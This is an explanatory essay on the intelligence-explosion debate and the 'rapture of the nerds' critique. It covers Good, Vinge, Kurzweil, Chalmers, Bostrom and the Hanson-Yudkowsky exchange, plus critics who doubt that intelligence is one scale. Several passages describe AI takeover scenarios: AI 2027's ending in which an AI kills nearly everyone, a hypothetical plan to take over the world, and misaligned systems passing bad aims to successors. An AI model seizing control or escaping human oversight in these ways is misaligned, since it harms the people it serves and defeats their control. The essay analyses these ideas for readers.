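# The "rapture of the nerds": critics of the story that AI will suddenly make itself superintelligent

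## The story of sudden superintelligence and why it is called a rapture

"The rapture of the nerds" is a mocking name for a forecast about artificial intelligence (AI), which critics see as an old Christian prophecy with a computer in the place of God. In the forecast, engineers build a machine as clever as they are. Since it is as good as they are at designing machines, it designs a better version of itself, which designs a better one still, and within days or months machines are far more intelligent than humans. Believers disagree about what comes next. An essayist for the Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, divides them into optimists, who expect an age of abundance, and "doomers", who expect catastrophe.

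*GOD-TIER AI?*, an essay in The Blaze that criticizes the story, tells it in its simplest form. One machine mind becomes good enough at technical design to build an improved version of itself, and after "perhaps mere hours" it is beyond human control. Writers on the subject call this a fast takeoff. Takeoff is the transition from artificial general intelligence (AGI) to superintelligence. An AGI is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do, and a superintelligence is one that is far better than the best humans at nearly all of it. A fast takeoff lasts hours to months, and a slow one lasts years or decades.

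### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

Irving John Good, a British statistician, published the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He developed it from talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963, according to a note of his that a blogger reprinted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

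Good's machine is by definition a better designer than any human. But the definition doesn't specify how long a redesign takes or whether each redesign is as easy as the one before, so his premises don't establish an "explosion". The philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom later tried to fill that gap. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. He also guessed that it would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", a good guess, since today's leading systems are artificial neural networks. His own summary of the paper ends in theological language, with Man constructing "the deus ex machina in his own image".

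Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, gave the idea its famous name, the "technological singularity". In an interview excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*, he recalled first using the term on a panel in 1982. He followed this in January 1983 with a short piece in the magazine *Omni*, which his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* describes as "my first in-print fling at the Singularity". The piece compared the arrival of intelligences greater than our own to the "knotted space-time" at the centre of a black hole, which nobody can see into. In it, Vinge also complained, as a novelist, that he could no longer write a realistic story set more than a century ahead without putting a nuclear war in between to slow progress down.

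Vinge gave the longer statement ten years later at a NASA symposium, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended. He listed four ways it might come: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and machines, and improvements to human biology. He credited the word "singularity" to the mathematician John von Neumann, who, a colleague recalled, had talked about an approaching "essential singularity" in human history. Vinge took von Neumann to mean ordinary progress going ever faster, but thought the essential thing was the creation of something smarter than a human.

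Vinge is also one source of the idea that the change will be very fast. He asked what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the machines woke up, and he cited fiction by Greg Bear as a picture of great changes "in a matter of hours". According to the SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity*, the Bear story he cited is *Blood Music*, in which biological technology, not computers, sets off the change. Vinge was less certain than his reputation suggests. He described a future in which hardware stops improving because nobody can automate the design work, nothing ever "wakes up", and people look back on the period as a golden age. But he also thought that if the singularity can happen, it will, because each advance in automation gives such a large competitive advantage that no law could prevent it.

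Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, put firm dates on the story. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as predicting that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do", and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with their machines. These dates are sixteen years apart, so the best-known prophet of the singularity does not forecast a takeoff over a weekend, and he expects humans to become more intelligent along with the machines. In 2010 Kurzweil rated his own past forecasts 86 percent accurate, though some independent estimates were much lower.

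### The loop, the explosion and the singularity

People often use "recursive self-improvement", "intelligence explosion" and "singularity" interchangeably. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes them as the mechanism, the process and the end state, respectively. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. The intelligence explosion is the claim that this loop would speed up until machine ability far exceeded human ability. The singularity, as futurists use the word, is the break in history that would result.

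In mathematics, "singularity" has a stricter meaning: a point where a curve goes to infinity. Some early believers took that meaning literally. In 1997 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then eighteen and later a leading voice on the dangers of superintelligence, calculated that AIs would reach infinite speed three years after they matched humans. His calculation survives in a reply by Damien Sullivan, posting as The Low Golden Willow (1997), in the thread *Singularity: Generation gap*.

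An assumption that computers double in speed for every eighteen months of design work gives exactly that figure. Let the designers themselves be computers. The first doubling takes eighteen months. The designers now work twice as fast, so the next takes nine months, the one after that four and a half, and

18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months.

Infinitely many doublings fit into three years. If each doubling instead needs twice as much design work as the last, the faster designers only just keep up. Every doubling then takes eighteen months, and the curve is an ordinary exponential, which never reaches infinity. If the work grows faster than that, progress slows down even though machines are doing all of it. Sullivan made the same objection more briefly, asking whether Yudkowsky really did not believe in "sigmoid curves", S-shaped curves that rise steeply and then flatten.

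The loop of AI helping to build better AI can therefore run without any explosion. An explosion could also stop at some physical limit, well short of a mathematical singularity, and still be alarming to live through. Vinge's singularity, which is a limit on what people can foresee, could come from biology without any machine redesigning itself. Evidence that AI now helps to build AI supports the claim that the loop exists, but claims about an explosion or a singularity need further argument.

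### The Rapture, and who made the joke

Many American evangelical Christians believe in the Rapture, an event at the end of the world when Christ will take living believers up to heaven, together with the faithful dead. In the most popular version, the rest of humanity stays behind for a time of terrible suffering. The belief is based mainly on a passage in Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. In an extract on the bookseller Powell's site, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier remembered seeing paintings of the Rapture in petrol stations and hardware stores in rural New Mexico. They usually showed cars crashing because their virtuous drivers had just vanished. Lanier wrote that books on the singularity are as common in computer science departments as pictures of the Rapture are in evangelical bookshops.

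The forecast most resembles the rapture when it includes uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer. In that version, a chosen few soon leave their bodies and escape death, all at once, while everyone else is left behind. In *the rapture of the nerds* (it.gen.nz, 2009), a New Zealand commentator took uploading to be the phrase's original target. Many critics now use the phrase against the whole story of runaway AI, including versions in which nobody escapes death.

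The joke began among people who took the idea seriously. The Extropians were an online group of technology-loving libertarians in the 1990s, and *A double feature on the extropians* lists Yudkowsky and Bostrom among the prominent members. On 2 December 1996, Anders Sandberg complained of "singularity-worship" on the group's mailing list. He wrote that too many Extropians saw the singularity as inevitable, with no better support than Marxists had for the dictatorship of the proletariat. Forste (1996) agreed in *Singularity-worship* and regretted all the talk of "the Rapture, er, I mean, Singularity". Yudkowsky (1996) replied within hours that he could see why his view looked like "religious ecstasy", but that he had drawn it from experience of minds cleverer than his own, "not from the tradition of the Apocalypse".

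By September 1997, people were using the joke as a label. Sullivan wrote of "the Rapturists here", and Yudkowsky objected to being called one. A day later, Clemmensen (1997) suspected that he too counted as a "singularity rapturist", and did not seem to mind. In June 1999, the business magazine Red Herring (1999) reported that Extropians themselves joked about "the technorapture".

Most people credit the phrase to the Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod, who popularised it, though it is unproven that he coined the wording. A character in his novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) speaks of "the Rapture for nerds", and Shalizi (1999) quoted those words in a review, *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*. The Los Angeles Review of Books names the novel as the first use. The novelist Charles Stross also credited MacLeod, in remarks that Canavan (2008) reproduced on a blog. But in an online conversation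 with readers, Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb's *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012), Stross reported that MacLeod said he got the phrase elsewhere, though Stross could not remember where. The comparison itself is at least two years older than the novel.

The familiar form, with "of" instead of "for", owes much to Stross and his fellow novelist Cory Doctorow. Doctorow and Stross (2004), in *Argosy Magazine (with Charlie Stross)*, used "Geek Rapture" in a comic story, and Doctorow admits in his note to it that they "nicked" the title *The Rapture of the Nerds* from MacLeod. Their 2012 novel of that name follows a technophobic Welsh potter on an Earth that most of humanity has abandoned to live as software. Other variants include Richard Dooling's book *Rapture for the Geeks* (2008), released by a large publisher, and "nerd rapture", which had appeared by January 2010 as the entire text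 of a comment on the discussion site MetaFilter (2010). The comparison is still in use. Gilman (2026), in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, discussed singularities and raptures with the *Wired* editor Kevin Kelly this September.

Few of the people who spread the phrase felt only contempt for the idea. Stross called himself "a skeptic, not a hater" and thought that uploading to an AI heaven would be "kind of cool". Sullivan (2005), in *Which Singularity Don't You Want?*, pointed out that the nerds in MacLeod's novel turn out to be right. They get their Rapture and are conscious afterwards, a detail that people who quote the novel tend to leave out.

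### From one machine to a whole laboratory

Sullivan's 2005 post urged people to specify which singularity they were tired of. He put the "Technorapture", in which everything accelerates over a few hours and everyone on Earth is uploaded, at one extreme. Near the other, he put the claim that people will learn to raise intelligence and that the results will matter. People still need to specify which version they mean, because the one AI researchers discuss has become very different from the popular one.

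In the popular version, a single program rewrites its own code over a weekend, alone, on the computers it already has. Researchers instead describe a loop in which an AI company, or the whole industry, improves. AI systems write a growing share of the company's code, run some of its experiments and produce some of its training data. As a result, the next model arrives sooner or is better than it otherwise would be, and it takes over more of the work. The loop still includes people, chips and experiments that take weeks, for as long as the work needs them. The pace of improvement depends on how much each turn of the loop adds and how long it takes, and researchers can try to measure both.

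Zhang and colleagues distinguish weak self-improvement, which raises a system's performance within a fixed method and has diminishing returns, from strong self-improvement, which raises the system's ability to improve, so that gains might compound. They reviewed language models that revise their own answers, prompts or surrounding code, and concluded that no deployed system had convincingly reached the strong form. Most such loops level off quickly, and even the most sophisticated depend on outside tests and criteria that human engineers write. This dependence is a serious obstacle to the weekend story but a weaker one to the laboratory story, since a laboratory has engineers and outside tests and can keep using them.

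Confusing the two versions helps both sides. A critic can refute the story of the lone program and believe that the one about the laboratory is refuted too, and an enthusiast can cite AI-written code as though it proved that an AI will make itself superintelligent over a weekend. The meaning of "singularity" has also shifted. On 25 July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, argued that he was wrong. But Altman meant continuing exponential growth with no decisive tipping point, whereas Vinge meant an opaque wall across the future.

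### What the phrase accuses people of

Someone who calls all this a nerd rapture may be making any of four charges, and they do not stand or fall together.

Good treats intelligence as something a machine can have more of in every area, and in popular versions of his argument it becomes a power that solves any problem. Stross complained that in fiction the singularity had become "magic pixie dust that could do anything". Vinge himself saw part of the difficulty when he asked whether a dog would ever reach a human insight if its brain ran fast enough to fit in a thousand years of thought.

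Some critics accept that machines may become very intelligent but deny that their intelligence must grow at a runaway pace. Sullivan argued in 2005 that a smarter being is probably more complicated, so it may need all of its extra intelligence just to achieve the next improvement of the same size.

Critics compare the story to religion. It has a sudden end of the age, salvation from death and a small group who saw it coming, and critics suspect that believers hold it for the reasons people hold religious beliefs. In his introduction to an interview with Kurzweil, *When the Singularity is More Than a Literary Device*, Doctorow could not tell whether the singularity was "a technical belief system or a spiritual one".

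Political criticism of the story has grown with the industry's wealth. In *The Singularity Cult*, the science journalist John Horgan wrote that smirking at the believers is no longer enough, now that technology billionaires are close to a president who has cut AI regulation. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) accuses the industry's "prophets" of presenting godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can protect everyone else from it.

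## The case for a rapid takeoff

Chalmers worked mainly on whether each redesign is as easy as the last, and Bostrom on how long the redesigns take. Good had left both questions open.

### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set the argument out in steps, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails. By "AI" he meant a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

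1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers added "absent defeaters" to every line of his argument. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, an energy shortage, a ban, or the machines' own reluctance. By "before long" he meant within centuries, and by "soon after" he meant within decades, although he thought "within years" would also be reasonable. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years.

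Chalmers supported the first premise by noting that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers who can plan ahead should be able to do it faster. For the second, he argued that people can nearly always improve software once they have it. The third premise, which produces the explosion, depends on what he called the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

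Suppose that intelligence can be measured in numbers, and that people build a machine 10 percent more intelligent than themselves. According to the thesis, this machine can build one that is 10 percent more intelligent than anything people could have built, and so 10 percent more intelligent than itself. After 49 such generations, the newest machine is over a hundred times as intelligent as the people who started the process. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, every machine is still more intelligent than its maker, but none is ever more than about 21 percent more intelligent than people.

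Chalmers needed the thesis to hold only for one kind of machine that people can build, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. His evidence was that small differences in design ability seem to have large effects. He suggested that Alan Turing was not very different from an average person, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that a single example from the early days of computing cannot show that the returns will last. Chalmers had a stronger argument that evolution is unlikely to have stopped just short of the highest intelligence possible. If he is right, machines have room to improve, but we still don't know how hard the improvements would be.

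A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences at Berkeley parodied Good's argument. A "superteacher" would be better at teaching than any existing teacher. Since training teachers is a kind of teaching, the superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Chalmers retold this in a second paper called *The Singularity*, a reply to 26 commentaries on the first. He answered that a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and that the limits of the human brain may make the gains shrink. A defender of the intelligence explosion can say that machine design has no such fixed limit. But the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so to be convincing, Good's argument also needs facts about how hard it is to design better machines. Chalmers agreed that the matter may depend largely on the proportionality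 thesis, and was disappointed that none of the commentators had concentrated on it.

The thesis also leaves open how long a generation lasts. If each of the 49 generations took two years, the process would take almost a century. To argue for a quick takeoff, Chalmers added that machines beyond the human level will probably run on hardware much faster than the brain. He held that this "speed explosion" and the intelligence explosion could each happen without the other.

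### Bostrom's model

Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, is about this question of speed. As *Superintelligence 6*, an online guide to the relevant chapter, summarises it, he expressed the pace of improvement as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort applied to improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. When it is high, a lot of effort produces a small gain.

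Bostrom expected the top of the fraction, the effort put into improving the system, to grow. At first, human engineers supply nearly all of that effort, and a promising project attracts more of them. Later the system passes a point he called the crossover, after which it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone outside it does. From then on, each gain in ability also adds to the effort behind the next gain.

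He also gave reasons why the bottom of the fraction might be small just when a machine reaches human level. Its owners could buy more computers and run more copies of it. If it could read with understanding at machine speed, it could get through the Library of Congress in weeks. A single missing idea might also have been holding it back, in which case its ability would jump when somebody found the idea. Finally, he borrowed Yudkowsky's argument that a dull person and Einstein are almost in the same place on a scale of intelligence that includes mice and chimpanzees, though people think of them as opposite ends of the scale. A steadily improving machine could therefore pass from one to the other in a month.

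His worked example begins at the crossover. Let I be the machine's intelligence, in units that make I = 1 at that moment, when the machine contributes as much effort as all the people. The people's effort stays at 1 and the machine's effort is I, so the total is 1 + I. Bostrom supposed that recalcitrance is proportional to 1/I, which means that a machine twice as intelligent is half as hard to improve. Dividing by 1/I is the same as multiplying by I, so

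dI/dt = kI(1 + I), where k = (ln 2)/18 per month.

This value of k makes I double every eighteen months when people do all the work, which is roughly how fast computing power grew in the past. Starting from I = 1 at t = 0, the solution is

I/(1 + I) = ½ × 2^(t/18).

When I reaches 2, the left side is 2/3, so 2^(t/18) = 4/3 and the machine has taken about 7.5 months to double its intelligence. When I reaches 1,000, t is 17.97 months, so multiplying its intelligence by another five hundred takes only about 10.5 months more. As t approaches 18, the right side approaches 1, and the left side can approach 1 only if I goes to infinity.

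The assumption about recalcitrance does most of the work here. Suppose the machine starts at the same speed and feeds all its intelligence back into the effort just as before, but recalcitrance changes differently:

| Recalcitrance as I grows | Time for I to double | Time for I to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion to 1/I | 7.5 months | just under 18 months |
| Stays the same | 10.5 months | 13.5 years |
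| Rises in proportion to I | 15.4 months | about 2,150 years |

The three cases are hard to tell apart in the first year but later diverge by centuries. Only the first reaches infinity at a finite date. The second is close to ordinary exponential growth, and the third is close to linear growth, even though a machine is doing nearly all the work.

Bostrom based his assumption of falling recalcitrance on the history of computing. If a roughly constant amount of human effort doubled the power of computers every eighteen months, each improvement must have become easier in proportion to the power already reached. Thorstad disputes that effort was constant, because the chip industry kept up the doubling only by putting far more people and money into research. Bostrom offered the growth curve as an illustration and accepted that physical limits would stop it before it reached infinity.

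His conclusion was also weaker than the curve suggests. He thought a slow takeoff was unlikely but not impossible. He defined a fast takeoff as one that lasts minutes to days, a moderate one as months to years, and a slow one as decades or centuries, so his eighteen-month example is a moderate takeoff.

### Yudkowsky against Hanson

Yudkowsky had made a bolder case in 2008, in a blog debate with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. They later published it as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their word for a very sudden burst of self-improvement.

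Yudkowsky distinguished between a designer and the things it designs. Natural selection designed cats, but cats do not change how it works. Human brains invented science, which made later discoveries easier, but science has not yet rebuilt the brain. Throughout history, designs have improved faster and faster while the designer has stayed almost the same. The rare inventions that did improve the designer, as sex improved natural selection, began new eras. An AI that understood its own workings would be the first designer able to improve every part of itself, so he thought the past growth of economies or species was a poor guide to what it would do.

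Yudkowsky compared an AI improving itself to a pile of uranium. In a pile of any size, neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons. In a small pile the reaction dies out, but above a certain size it runs away. Similarly, an AI that was improving itself slowly might start improving much faster as soon as it got hold of more computers. He pointed out that the brains of human ancestors took about five million years to grow fivefold, while a successful AI might spread to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

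Yudkowsky answered the objection that each equal step forward in intelligence might need exponentially more work than the last. He argued that natural selection had applied roughly constant pressure to the human line, and had not needed exponentially more time for each step towards the human brain. This is real evidence against the idea that intelligence becomes impossibly hard to improve below the human level. It is much weaker evidence about what happens above that level, which natural selection hasn't reached. He admitted that such analogies could at best support qualitative predictions, and he did not believe that mathematics could predict the path of a takeoff.

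Hanson thought there was nothing new about tools that help to make better tools. He imagined a company called UberTool that plans to improve its own tools in secret until it can take over the world, and asked what would persuade an investor that the plan could work. The closest real example he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had foreseen the future of computing more clearly than almost anyone, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools require thousands of small insights as well as a few great ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools.

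In Hanson's rival picture, at least as Yudkowsky summarised it, no single AI takes off. Many different AIs each become very good at particular kinds of work and trade their skills and knowledge with one another, and together with human firms they improve much faster than today's economy does. The gains spread through the world's markets. (Yudkowsky warned that he might be misdescribing his opponent, who expected computer copies of human brains to come before this kind of AI anyway.)

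Hanson expected rapid change. According to Yudkowsky, he thought the next great transition would bring an economy that doubles every month, compared with about every two decades at recent growth rates. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether one project could get far ahead of all the others, which matters a great deal to anyone who fears that a single machine will take over.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Hanson wanted people to test new theories on familiar cases before applying them to the distant future, and he thought Yudkowsky's theory of designers had not passed such a test. Yudkowsky asked which tested idea would have let anyone predict human intelligence before humans existed. Hanson conceded that an observer at the time might not have had enough evidence to predict it.

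Since then, Yudkowsky and Hanson have each been partly right. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could build a machine that does human-quality research in one field but can't learn many other jobs. Today's leading models are general, and Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, finds it very hard to name a task that AI researchers would confidently say is out of reach. But Yudkowsky also thought it unlikely that programmers would push a system smoothly up to average human ability while the system itself contributed little, and he said that this would count against him to some degree. Something like this has happened at several competing companies, which is closer to Hanson's picture of progress along a broad front.

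### Researchers that can be copied

Most defenders today argue from the laboratory, not from the lone program. A human researcher takes decades to raise and train. But once an AI system can do research, its owner can run as many copies as the available chips allow, and can run them faster than people think. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of the subject, the amount of AI labour is then

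L = C × A,

where C is the amount of computing power and A is how efficiently the AI uses it. If a discovery halves the computing power that each AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many researchers. Those researchers look for further savings, which makes room for still more researchers, and nobody has to build a new chip factory. Progress speeds up only if the extra labour outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

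Strictly speaking, this is an explosion in how much work AI can do, not in how intelligent it is. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats it as a lower limit on what might happen, because the AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. Chalmers made a similar argument in reply to a critic who doubted that machines could get far beyond human intelligence. Even if they couldn't, he wrote, enough speed and enough copies might produce something close to superintelligence. He asked readers to imagine a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years.

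This version of the argument avoids some weak points in the older ones. It requires only AI that is good at AI research, not a single scale of intelligence. It also doesn't depend on one brilliant machine, because a laboratory can run thousands of copies of an AI to produce the thousands of small insights that Hanson said were needed. But the research would still require chips and experiments, and the argument still depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find.

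The best-known story of a rapid takeoff is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to automate its programming early in 2027 and then the rest of its research. The company runs hundreds of thousands of copies of its AI, each generation helps build the next, and OpenBrain has superintelligence by about the end of the year. In one of the story's two endings, the company keeps racing against a Chinese rival and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control.

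*AI 2027* presents this as a concrete picture of one possible future. Kokotajlo's best guess for the arrival of AGI was 2028 when the scenario came out, and around 2030 by November 2025. A later date makes the scenario less accurate about when AGI will arrive, but it doesn't refute its account of how fast progress would be once AI took over the research, since someone could expect AGI in 2050 and still expect superintelligence a year later.

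The speed of a takeoff would depend partly on the generation time, which is how long one full turn of the self-improvement loop takes. A team may be able to rewrite the software around a model in days, while a new kind of chip takes years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that if the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, the growth curve never reaches infinity in finite time, however large the gain from each turn. This limit does not appear in many of the usual equations because they treat improvement as continuous.

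Even with a fixed generation time and no mathematical singularity, growth can still be extraordinary. Suppose each generation takes six months and adds the square of the current level to that level. Starting from 1, the level rises to 2, then 6, then 42, then 1,806 within two years. Nobody knows whether AI research could produce gains like that.

### What the defenders disown

Critics often attack claims that careful defenders do not make. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* expresses doubt that anyone in the field expects AI to become literally infinite. A model with a singularity is supposed to fit part of the rise and then break down, just as an exponential curve can describe the early spread of an epidemic but not its end.

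Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but Chalmers claimed only that the idea deserves to be taken very seriously. Chalmers thought that if it didn't happen, the most likely reason would be that people, or the machines themselves, chose not to continue.

Conitzer quotes a post in which two representatives of the AI company Anthropic argue that recursive self-improvement alone would not immediately change how factories, societies or markets work. More intelligence, they write, "can't hold elections sooner than a constitution dictates". By contrast, the paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months.

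The disagreement is about the outcome as well as the speed. In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group, at an event run by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, that tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would be acceptable. The members' proposals ranged from better computer security to making sure that AI would not send out probes and take over most of the universe. He came to think that they were imagining different outcomes: a much stronger version of today's AI that stays mostly on computers, an AI that runs its own factories, or one whose thinking people could not follow at all.

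Proponents of a rapid takeoff can less easily disown the popular story's claim about speed. Bostrom allowed that a takeoff might last only minutes, and in some of his scenarios the machine's ability doubles within seconds. Yudkowsky similarly described five minutes of hardware expansion. Critics who object to a takeoff over a weekend are therefore answering a claim that serious people have defended, although in the laboratory version a takeoff usually takes months or years.

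A slow takeoff could also be dangerous. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that takeoff would probably be slow. A year later he described how people might gradually lose control of the future by handing more and more decisions to systems whose goals differ slightly from their own. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives reasons to worry even about a feedback loop that only speeds up research. AI might improve faster than safety research or governments can keep up with, and each new model might be so far ahead of the last that nobody can learn from the mistakes of the models in between. A single AI with bad aims could also pass them on to every successor it helps build, even if the loop ran slowly.

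## Critics who say intelligence is not a single quantity that can be turned up

Bostrom's equation contains a number, I, for how intelligent a machine is, and each of Chalmers's generations adds 10 percent to a similar number. Some critics deny that such a number exists. Others accept that machines may become cleverer but doubt that cleverness alone would let them build better machines or take over the world. The best-known versions of these objections date from 2016 to 2021, when most AI systems did one job, such as playing Go or sorting photographs. Some critics also predicted what AI would never be like, and by late 2026 there is enough evidence to check those predictions.

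### Whether there is a scale

Kevin Kelly (2017) objected to Bostrom's drawing of intelligence as a line with small animals near one end and geniuses near the other. He compared it to the old picture of evolution as a ladder with humans at the top. He wrote that bacteria and cockroaches have as long a history of successful reproduction as people, so they are just as highly evolved. No one can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence either. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in other ways. Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept", and that technology will produce many new kinds of mind, none of them above all the others.

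The programmer Maciej Ceglowski had made a similar complaint in a talk in Zagreb, published as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). He called it the argument from "wooly definitions". People use "general intelligence" to mean humanlike reasoning, skill at designing AI, insight into human behaviour, command of language, or accurate prediction, and a machine might have a lot of one and little of another. He particularly distrusted the idea that intelligence is like processor speed, so that any sufficiently smart machine could imitate a lesser mind. He argued that without a definition, nobody knows whether intelligence can be maximised, and that perhaps anything much cleverer than a person would be crippled by despair.

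Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, answered Kelly in CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. He compared intelligence to playing centre field in baseball, which takes several separate skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Every major-league centre fielder is far better at the job than Felten because they beat him at all of those skills. In the same way, a machine that was better than people at every kind of thinking would be smarter than people, however many kinds there are. Felten expected machines to get there gradually, passing people in one kind of thinking after another.

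His answer doesn't cover a machine that is better at some things and worse at others, where the verdict depends on how much each thing counts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, imagine someone who lists every type of mental task, gives each a weight and calculates that a system has an intelligence of 3.56. Another list, with equally sensible weights, would give a very different figure. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. A system can have more or less of that ability, but it can vary in too many respects to be measured by one number. They expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some tasks and worse than people at others.

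For AI systems alone, though, researchers have found something like a scale. They give many tests to many models and check whether the models that do well on one test also do well on the rest. If so, a single number for each model, called a general factor, can account for most of the variation in the scores. In people, a general factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, put it at 90 percent for nineteen language models on five standard tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) put it at 75 percent for a larger sample of 156 models on ten tests. The research group Epoch AI combines 39 tests into one index, and its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single dimension fits the scores well. "Claudiness" is a smaller second dimension, named after Anthropic's Claude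 models.

This is weaker evidence for a single underlying ability than it looks. Later models are better than earlier ones at nearly everything, and they all learn from much the same text, so their scores on different tests would rise together even if the tests measured separate abilities. Krakauer also found that the general factor shrank after companies began releasing models specialised in step-by-step reasoning. On four tests it fell from 92 percent to 64 percent, although these figures come from only eight and four models respectively. Other studies have found two or three factors, mainly because they used different models and sets of tests, according to the *ADELE technical blog*.

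Even a good ranking of models would not give Bostrom and Chalmers what they need, which is a quantity. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test isn't 50 percent better at mathematics than someone who gets 4, as *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out, and the gaps between scores on Epoch's index depend on its designers' assumptions. Nobody can say what it means for one machine to be twice as intelligent as another. In Bostrom's worked example, I goes to infinity within eighteen months. But suppose we measure the same machine by J = I/(1 + I), which puts all machines in exactly the same order as I does. Then

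J = ½ × 2^(t/18),

and the machine makes an ordinary exponential climb from ½ to 1 over the same eighteen months.

Kelly ran into this problem when he asked Kurzweil for evidence that AI was improving exponentially. Kurzweil replied that AI improves by levels, at a steady rate, and that each level takes exponentially more computation and complexity than the last. Whether that is exponential progress depends on whether one measures the levels reached or the computation and complexity needed to reach them.

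Defenders can avoid the difficulty by measuring how much research AI systems do instead of how intelligent they are. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that without a ranking of intelligence "it can't be intelligence that grows exponentially". But the amount of research can still grow exponentially, and a company can estimate it without deciding what intelligence is. The objection is therefore much stronger against Bostrom's equation than against the version of the argument in which a whole laboratory speeds up.

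Kelly also asked why human intelligence shouldn't already be the maximum. Ceglowski, though a critic himself, gave a good answer while setting out Bostrom's premises in his Idle Words talk. Before the industrial age, someone who saw a cheetah might have thought that nothing could go faster. Motorcycles are faster, but evolution could produce them only by first producing people. Intelligence probably has some natural limit too, but there is no reason to assume that we are near it.

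Ceglowski himself doubted that anyone could turn intelligence up. He argued that he couldn't find the part of his brain that was good at neurosurgery, operate on it, and repeat the procedure until he was the greatest neurosurgeon in history, because the parts of a brain are too interconnected. He thought neural networks were probably similar, since they had succeeded by absorbing huge amounts of data and a finished network had no obvious place to tinker "short of retraining on even more data". This is a good objection to the idea of a program that rewrites itself over a weekend, but AI companies retrain their models all the time, and AI systems can help with the next round.

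### The no-free-lunch theorem

Kelly's second objection was that minds involve trade-offs, like anything engineers build. He compared a general-purpose mind to a Swiss army knife, which does many jobs passably but none very well. He also didn't think human minds were general.

François Chollet, who created Keras, a popular tool for building neural networks, gave this idea a mathematical basis in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He relied on the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method does better than chance on average across all possible problems.

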